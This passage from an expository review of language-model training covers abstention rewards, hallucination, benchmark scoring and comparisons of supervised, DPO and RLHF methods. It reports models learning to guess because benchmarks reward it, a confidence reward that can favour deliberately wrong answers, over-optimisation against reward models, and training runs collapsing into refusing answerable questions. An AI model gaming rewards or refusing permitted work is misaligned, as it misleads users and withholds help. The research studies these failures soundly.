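The expected score of answering is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. If the chance is only 60%, the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points. The table gives the expected score of answering at other thresholds.

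| Chance of being right | t = 0 (errors cost nothing) | t = 0.5 (errors cost 1) | t = 0.75 (errors cost 3) | t = 0.9 (errors cost 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |

The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, and some school examinations have used similar penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the threshold in the question, so that a single model can answer more or less cautiously as required. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

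Wei and colleagues trained models with the version that deducts 1 point for an error. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward for correctness alone gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so training doesn't favor one over the other. With the three-way reward, abstention scores above average whenever the wrong answers in the group outnumber the correct ones.

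The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B without a search tool, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. Here a hallucination is a wrong answer to the whole question. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
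| Supervised tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Reward for correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The model trained on supervised labels and the one trained with the three-way reward declined about equally often. The reward-trained model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, whereas on the questions the supervised model did answer, it was no more accurate than the original model. The reward-trained model also retained its maths ability, solving 84.6% of the grade-school problems and declining 2.7%.

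A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns −1, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 mean that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Wei and colleagues tried these rewards on a version of the CRAG test where the model could use retrieved documents. The model declined to answer 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the time, and was wrong 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar control over several models and datasets, with larger models losing less accuracy.

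*TIAR* (2026) argues that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes that the reward for abstaining be 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Answering and abstaining still break even at a 50% success rate, but the model gains more from abstaining on hard questions and loses more from abstaining on easy ones.

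### Models that never abstain and models that always do

Goldberg noted that a model that never says "I don't know" cannot earn a reward for it. Wei and colleagues' supervised model never declined to answer. Even if a model abstains once in a thousand answers, 99.2% of groups of eight answers will contain no abstention to reinforce. Goldberg's solution is to begin with supervised examples of "I don't know", even if they are attached to the wrong questions, and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* also found that this kind of supervised training can help if applied carefully.

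He also worried that a model might learn to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs with the three-way reward in which abstention spreads very quickly and never recedes. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training always reinforces abstention. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score and learning stops.

The KL penalty might seem to prevent this, because it pulls the model back towards a reference model that answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let the model answer with probability $p=\sigma(v)$, let $q$ be the chance that its answer is correct, and let an error cost $\lambda$ points. The gradient for $v$ is

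$$p(1-p)\,\Big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\Big]$$

where $v_0$ is the reference model's value. The first part in the brackets comes from the reward and the last part from the KL penalty, and $p(1-p)$ multiplies both. At $p=0.5$ this factor is 0.25, but at $p=0.001$ it is about 0.001. As the model stops answering, the force that should bring it back fades along with the force that pushed it away. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would avoid this, since the penalty would then grow without limit, but RLHF doesn't use that version.

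This would do little harm if every question had its own $v$, because the model would then stop answering only the questions it tends to get wrong. But questions share parameters in a network, so learning to decline hard questions can make the model decline easy ones too. Che and colleagues showed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions on which always answering would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

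A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and gave no answers for about 6,000 steps before it began to answer again. Collapse was easier in these experiments than it would be in a chat model, because Che and colleagues chose the mixture to produce it and made the model's first token determine whether it answered. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse, perhaps because the questions were easier relative to the penalty.

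GRPO can also undo the developer's choice of threshold, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If seven of eight answers are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer gets a normalized score of −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the spread. A correct answer in its place would get +2.6. When answers are rare, the effective threshold is therefore 50%, regardless of the penalty the developer sets.

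Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence $c$. The developer sets a confidence threshold only at deployment and hides answers that fall below it. The reward for the report is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its average is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. Used alone, this reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it reports that chance accurately, but it could score 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding 2 points for a correct answer fixes this by raising the honest attempt's average to 1.39, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 1.

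With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A simple predictor estimated the model's confidence from its internal state, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### What human comparisons can teach

All these rewards depend on a checker that has the correct answer. RLHF relies on people's judgements instead, and Schulman doubted that they were enough. According to The Decoder's account of his talk, he noted that rankings show which of two answers is better but not by how much. He also said that raters often lack the information to verify a claim, so the reward follows "what's convincing, what sounds right".

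The Bradley–Terry model gives answers numerical scores, but the gaps between scores reflect how consistently raters agree, not how much harm an error does. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and 95% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Both gaps are then 2.9 points, so a language model maximizing its expected score should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Raising that threshold to 75% would require the second gap to be three times the first, which means raters would have to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer in all but one of 6,860 comparisons.

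Unverified claims are a bigger problem. If the same raters recognise only a third of wrong answers and treat the rest as correct, they will prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 35% of the time. Wrong answers then score higher than "I don't know", so the model does better by guessing, however unlikely it is to be right. RLHF can therefore teach a model to abstain only to the extent that raters notice mistakes.

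Goldberg's readers argued over InstructGPT results that seem to count against RLHF here. In a chart by Ouyang and colleagues, the supervised models hallucinate least, even less than the base models, but the chart combines models of different sizes. According to the reader who defended RLHF, the separate graphs show that the supervised model has the advantage only at 175 billion parameters. The same reader added that RLHF was better at attempting the right task and obeying explicit constraints, and counted failures at these as kinds of hallucination, which is too broad a use of the word.

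The dispute over size doesn't help the case for RLHF, since the largest model most resembles those that companies later released. But the chart covers only tasks where the model is given a text, so it provides little evidence about whether either kind of training teaches a model to admit that it doesn't know something.

In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the RLHF model declined to answer more often than the original model, but the answers it gave were right less often. It made fewer errors on CRAG, the benchmark used for training, and more on the other three benchmarks.

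Preference pairs can improve accuracy when the judge checks the facts. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues had the model write several biographies of each person and used an automatic fact-checker to pick the chosen and rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the share of claims that were supported to 41.6%, above the pretrained model's 39.1%. When they instead took the chosen biography from the model with access to documents and the rejected one from the model without it, the supported share fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 35 errors instead of about 22.

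Every chosen answer in the second set came from the more accurate writer, so the preferences were reasonable. But the model had no way to learn which unfamiliar details were true, and may only have learned to write in more detail. Ordinary preference rewards can have a similar effect because they tend to favour long, detailed answers. For Llama-2 70B, Lin and colleagues added a separate set of factuality pairs for prompts that ask for facts, along with demonstrations from the model itself. The share of supported claims was 5.6 points higher than with standard supervised tuning and DPO, and the answers were about as helpful, winning 51.2% of comparisons.

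The most encouraging result for preference training comes from Becker and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 at successive stages of its training.

| Olmo 3 7B | Refusals out of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
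| Recall Rewrite, from the same base model | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

DPO made the model decline to write far more biographies, but the model still stated more supported facts overall. Recall Rewrite reached a similar share of supported facts through supervised tuning alone. With it, the model refused less often but also stated fewer facts. On the broader test, DPO lowered the supported share from 77.9% to 76.6%, while Recall Rewrite reached 82.7%. The comparison does not show which preference pairs taught the model to decline. Neither this comparison nor the FLAME experiments isolate the effect of human raters. They show what preference training can do with suitable pairs, but not whether people would supply such pairs.

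### Tests that reward guessing

Even a developer who knows how to teach a model to abstain may have little reason to do it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

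Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and, on average, 70 if it guesses. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it would still score 60 by abstaining but would average −20 by guessing. A company choosing between a model that abstains and one that guesses on an ordinary leaderboard will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they expect a few extra hallucination tests to have little influence.

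They also argue that good calibration does not keep a pretrained model from making errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, since nothing else in the data helps it work them out. Saying "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but a model that imitates ordinary text won't say it often enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala adds that OpenAI's measurements show a well-calibrated base model that became less calibrated in later training, even as it hallucinated less.

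Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks concerns incentives, but they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. Wei and colleagues' experiment fills part of that gap. When they rewarded only correctness, as most benchmarks do, the model stopped abstaining altogether and gave more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, penalises guessing by deducting a point for each wrong answer and giving 0 for abstaining. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models on it had negative scores, meaning they gave more wrong answers than correct ones. A model that declined every question would have scored higher. These scores predate the leading models of late 2026, which may abstain more reliably. Che and colleagues also warn that training a model directly on this scoring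 rule can make it drift towards refusing everything, and that a negative score is one of the conditions under which this can happen.

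## Supervised and preference training compared

Preference training became standard before researchers had worked out most of the arguments about negative feedback, single demonstrations and guessing. Developers adopted it because human judges preferred the outputs it produced, first for summaries and then for instructions of all kinds. But the experiments that convinced them used far more human effort for preferences than for demonstrations, and later comparisons have had more mixed results.

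### The results that made preference training standard

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. They then applied RLHF with about 65,000 human comparisons. When labelers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own, they preferred those of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time.

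The preference-trained models had an advantage partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, the larger preference-trained model's summaries were still preferred to the human ones by labelers about 65% of the time. The same model also summarized news articles, which it had never trained on, almost as well as a model tuned on news summaries. Kirk and colleagues later found the same advantage on Reddit posts with a different base model.

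The supervised models learned only from what Reddit users had written, while the preference-trained models also benefited from thousands of hours of paid, closely monitored work by labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have had labelers spend a similar amount of time writing good demonstrations, but said this was too expensive. Their result shows that preference data can add a great deal to mediocre demonstrations, but not whether spending the same money on better demonstrations would have helped as much.

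For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which asked the model to generate text. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the pretrained GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the pretrained GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large.

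This comparison was uneven too. The supervised model had only the roughly 13,000 demonstrations, whereas InstructGPT also used rankings for a separate set of 33,000 prompts, which yield at least 198,000 pairs. The supervised model did benefit somewhat from preferences, because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose which version of it to keep.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language-processing tasks into instructions. The resulting models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations with a much larger but less suitable set therefore lowered the win rate about as much as preference training raised it. The researchers thought the public collections had too many classification and short-answer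 questions, and too little variety, to suit what customers wanted.

Computation was not much of an obstacle to preference training. For the largest InstructGPT model, preference training took about 12 times as much computation as supervised tuning, but the two together took less than 2% of what pretraining had used.

### The reasons given at the time

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why supervised tuning falls short. The loss doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless synonym, it rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations, and the model's own writing can drift away from the text it trained on. The first is a version of the single-demonstration problem. The second is close to the argument from negative feedback, since nothing in the data marks those demonstrations as bad. The third is a separate problem, usually called exposure bias.

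Ouyang and colleagues began with a broader objection to pretraining, that predicting the next word of a web page is a different aim from following instructions helpfully and safely. Instruction tuning already addresses much of this objection. They justified the preference stage mainly by its results.

Neither paper bases its case for preference training on the argument about guessing, although Schulman, who made that argument in his 2023 lecture, was one of the InstructGPT researchers. The InstructGPT labelers were told to reward humility about what one can know, which may have made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

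### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget for training examples has to decide how to split it between demonstrations and preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice in over 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tried budgets of up to 20,000 examples on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples. They trained each model on its demonstrations first, then on its preference pairs using DPO.

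With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mixes had a larger share of preference pairs. On every task except following precise instructions, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

In absolute numbers, the smaller budget consists of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs, and the larger one of 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The additional 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 pairs produced no measurable improvement, so the result is at least as much evidence of how soon demonstrations stop helping as of the value of preferences.

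The quality of the demonstrations may be part of the reason. For summarization, Raghavendra and colleagues used summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves, which labelers had already found worse than a good model's. Training on more of these would mostly teach the model to imitate mediocre writing more closely. In maths, where GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, the best mix of supervised and preference data was only modestly better than supervised tuning alone.

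Counting examples also treats demonstrations and comparisons as if they cost the same. When GPT-4o supplied the maths data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, so the same budget would buy about twice as many comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues cite similar prices for the two kinds of human work, with estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They recalculated their results for demonstrations costing from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. Spending mostly on preferences remained the better choice, except when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

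Preference training without demonstrations worked badly. On maths problems, the pretrained Llama often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt told it to reason step by step. DPO on 10,000 preference pairs encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the required format or improve accuracy much. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before preference training raised performance by 15–20% on tests like GSM8K.

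Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. DPO penalises the trained model for departing from its reference, so a pretrained model that rarely reasons in steps makes a poor reference. Weakening the penalty improved the maths results slightly. The form of the loss may also matter. If both answers in a pair use step-by-step reasoning, training on them teaches the model which reasoning is better but does little to make it reason in steps, whereas training on a demonstration directly raises the probability of the whole format.

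These runs cover only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and only preference training on stored answers. They do not show how the best division would change if the model kept writing new answers for a reward model to score.

### Better demonstrations

*LIMA* (2023) makes the best-known case for focusing on the quality of demonstrations. Its model was fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, human judges preferred its answers to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and to those of a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 examples. The paper takes this as strong support for its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all of its abilities in pretraining and needs tuning only to pick up a suitable style.

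The comparison with Alpaca is good evidence that quality can matter more than quantity. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence against preference training, because OpenAI started from a different pretrained model. Finding out whether preference training would add anything would require applying it to the LIMA model and comparing the result with the original.

A model can also win comparisons with wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either grade-school maths or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific models did much better on their tasks. Yet when GPT-4o judged the maths answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred those of the LIMA-style model, even though many were wrong, evidently because a pleasant style counted for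 more than correctness.

This is a problem for both sides, since most of the evidence for preference training also consists of win rates. A labeler comparing two summaries of a short post can check them against the post, so those judgements are probably more reliable than judgements of maths or unfamiliar facts.

The quality of demonstrations also affects experiments in which a language model replaces the human judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues noted that developers of open models usually took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 but preference judgements from the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement in the preference stage could therefore come from the stronger model rather than the kind of training.

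To separate the two, they trained several families of base models using a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The supervised models were trained on either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The others were first trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's judgements for the remaining 90%. GPT-4 also judged the final models' responses to 805 new instructions.

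After supervised tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, preference training improved win rates by more than 10 percentage points for some models, as earlier work would suggest. But supervised tuning alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that combination for every base model. When the preference-trained models were also first tuned on GPT-4's answers, preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

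Sharma and colleagues found this surprising because the test should have favoured preference training, which directly trained models to produce answers that the judging model would rate highly. However, the judge, GPT-4, had also written the demonstrations. It may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, which would most benefit the models trained to copy them. This objection applies less to the finding that preference training adds little after good demonstrations, since both models in that comparison had learned from GPT-4's answers.

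### Judging what one cannot write

Sharma and colleagues warn that the success of supervised tuning on a strong model's answers does not mean human demonstrations would work equally well. GPT-4 can write a detailed answer as easily as it can judge two, and judging may even take more computation because it has to read both answers first. People find writing much harder than judging. A paid annotator may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write a careful answer to every question, but can still recognise one.

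This reason for using preferences is separate from the three gaps. Even if demonstrations showed the model every acceptable answer and the annotators knew exactly what the model knew, a model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would only be as good as they are.

Poor human examples can severely limit a model trained to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues used a popular dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles in which the human summaries are the "highlights" from the news sites. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to these highlights. The researchers examined 20 cases where that preference was strong and found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore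 have written summaries that labelers liked less than the article's first three sentences.

A judge can lift a model above this ceiling without writing anything. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve. If the model writes two answers and a perfect judge picks the better one, the chosen answer will average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean. If the judge is right only 73% of the time, regardless of how much the answers differ in quality, the gain is still 0.26. With 16 answers and a perfect judge, it is 1.77. Training on the judge's choices can then shift the whole curve upwards, and the process can be repeated.

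A model trained by imitation can sometimes do better than its demonstrators. If it learns from many of them, it can avoid mistakes that only a few make, for instance when it is sampled at a low temperature. A developer can also have judges select the best answers and use those as demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues suggested trying supervised training on a subset of their comparison data. In that case the advantage still comes from the judging, even though the model is trained with a supervised loss.

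Preference training is also limited, because judges can only choose among the answers they see. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers usually rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. They train one copy of the student to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers and another on preferences over 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers. The second copy improves but remains well below the first, because the student almost never produces an answer as good as the teacher's typical one. Preference training could have overtaken imitation if some of the student's answers had ranked above the 80th percentile.

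The simulation may not explain their main results, though. In the real experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher, so the judge saw more than the student's own attempts. Sharma and colleagues also trained Llama 7B on preferences over answers from the much better Mistral 7B. Llama's win rate was 47.6%, compared with 45.0% when it learned from its own answers. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. If poor answers had held Llama back, Mistral's should have helped it more.

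Optimising too hard against the reward model also makes the outputs worse. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, labellers at first liked the summaries more and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

### Why a reward model should make no difference

The advantage of judging suggests a reason to collect preferences. It doesn't explain why developers train a reward model on them and then use it in reinforcement learning, when DPO can fit the language model to the same preferences directly. Swamy and colleagues argue that the two-stage method should not help, because a reward model can at best preserve the information in the human comparisons, and having the language model write more answers adds no new human judgements.

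They prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same model. Leave out the reference model for simplicity. The direct method uses the log-probability of an answer as its score and finds the model $\hat\pi$ that best predicts the judges' choices:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i\mid x^i) - \log\pi(y_l^i\mid x^i)\big)$$

A reward model learns from the same pairs with the same loss, except that its score $r$ replaces the log-probability. Suppose it can represent exactly the scoring functions that are log-probabilities of some language model in the class. Then it faces the same problem and finds the same solution, $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage, with a bonus for entropy $H(\pi)$ instead of the usual KL penalty, now maximises

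$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is zero, and the model reaches it only when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning therefore finds the same model as the direct method.

For example, suppose there are only two possible poems, and judges prefer the haiku to the limerick three times out of four. The direct method gives the haiku a probability of 0.75. The reward model learns a gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10 points. The best model under that reward makes the haiku $e^{1.10} = 3$ times as likely as the limerick, so its probability is again 0.75.

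A second theorem adds the reference model back and shows that RLHF and DPO then have the same solution, provided that this solution is among the models that training can reach. Both theorems also assume that each stage finds its exact optimum.

### Why on-policy training still wins

In practice, training on fresh answers does better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models, and tried to remove every other difference. The language model and the reward model started from the same supervised model and learned from the same human comparisons. The offline and on-policy versions both used the DPO loss with the same settings. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

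With GPT-4o as the judge, the on-policy version won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used a small part or all of the human comparisons. A round of on-policy training also improved a model already trained with DPO, without further human data. Neither result should occur if the theorems' assumptions hold, so one of those assumptions must fail enough to affect the results.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations from earlier work. The table shows the three that they tested by changing the experiment.

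| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy methods keep the model closer to the reference model | Use the same penalty for both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best model easier to find | Add prompts, nearly tripling the on-policy training data | Almost no further improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train on comparisons between summaries from a single model | On-policy training still improved the DPO model |

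Another suggestion is that feedback is more useful when it covers answers the model is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, because the feedback comes from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons. They claim to have shown that none of these factors is a complete explanation, but they don't claim to have ruled any of them out.

Reward models may also judge unfamiliar answers better than language models do. The experiments supported this. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a language model's log-probabilities did, though both had trained on the same comparisons. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. But this explanation is incomplete, because both models started from the same network and it is unclear why the reward model should learn more.

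Their own answer is that judging is simpler to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, you can judge a path by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If a network learns simple rules more readily than complicated ones, it would need fewer comparisons to become a good judge than to become a good writer. The reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains a model to write answers that satisfy it. DPO has to learn how to write directly from the same limited data.

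This explanation is compatible with the theorems. The two methods have the same solution when they search the same set of possibilities, but a preference for simple reward models narrows the search. A third theorem shows that, under further assumptions, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the language model directly if the fitting considers only models that are optimal for some simple reward. Training the reward model first is the only convenient way known to impose that restriction.

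For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of many attempts almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. One would expect this if judging a summary is a fairly simple task.

Swamy and colleagues then tested two cases where on-policy training should lose its advantage. In the first, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning and are about as simple to write as to judge. On-policy training improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, they kept normal summaries but scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the human one. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. On-policy training gave no improvement here, although another pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so the model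 had not reached the best possible score.

These predictions could have failed, which makes the explanation more convincing than one fitted to the results afterwards, but it is still a hypothesis. Two-word summaries also leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model can't learn the content of a particular human summary from other posts. If the explanation is right, the gap should close with enough data, but it stayed about the same for every amount they tried. They reply that the available comparisons may be far too few.

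The summarization results don't directly show whether preferences are better than demonstrations, because both methods used the same preferences. They do suggest that some of the benefit credited to human comparisons comes from learning a judge first. Inverse reinforcement learning learns a judge from demonstrations instead, and Swamy and colleagues cite work in which it beats ordinary supervised tuning. Demonstrations may therefore contain more useful information than next-token prediction extracts from them.

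Supervised tuning seems to be a poor way to teach a model to judge. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labelers preferred the summaries that the supervised model gave a higher probability. For pairs written by a preference-trained model, its choices matched the labelers' no more than half the time, and making the supervised model larger did not reliably help. The reward models matched the labelers 62% of the time. The larger reward model also detected errors in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

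### Exposure bias

Instruction tuning shares a weakness with behaviour cloning called exposure bias. The model trains only on a demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something no demonstrator would have written, the model has only a 61% chance of completing a 500-token answer without such a token. Once it writes one, it is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, and further mistakes may become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues listed this drift among their reasons for using preference training, which they expected to help most with long texts.

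Exposure bias is a reason to train on the model's own answers, whatever the source of the feedback. DPO on stored answers has the same weakness as supervised tuning, because the model learns from text it may not have generated.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much in language models. In robotics, practice usually helps because the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, as when a car that has drifted towards the edge of the road steers back. A language model can only add tokens, so it can't remove a false sentence it has already written unless the developer gives it some way to backtrack.

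The objection is strongest for short answers such as summaries. In a long solution to a maths problem, a model can write that an earlier step was wrong and try again. It doesn't need to delete the mistake if the reader only cares about the final result. The model could learn when to do this by practising on its own attempts, but not from demonstrations that contain no mistakes.

The two-word summaries do not help decide between exposure bias and the idea that judging is simpler, because mistakes cannot accumulate in two words and both explanations predict that the gap will disappear. The ROUGE-L experiment is more informative because its summaries were of normal length. If recovering from mistakes were the main benefit, training on the model's own summaries should still have helped. It didn't, although a reward model that had failed to learn the ROUGE-L score could have hidden the benefit.
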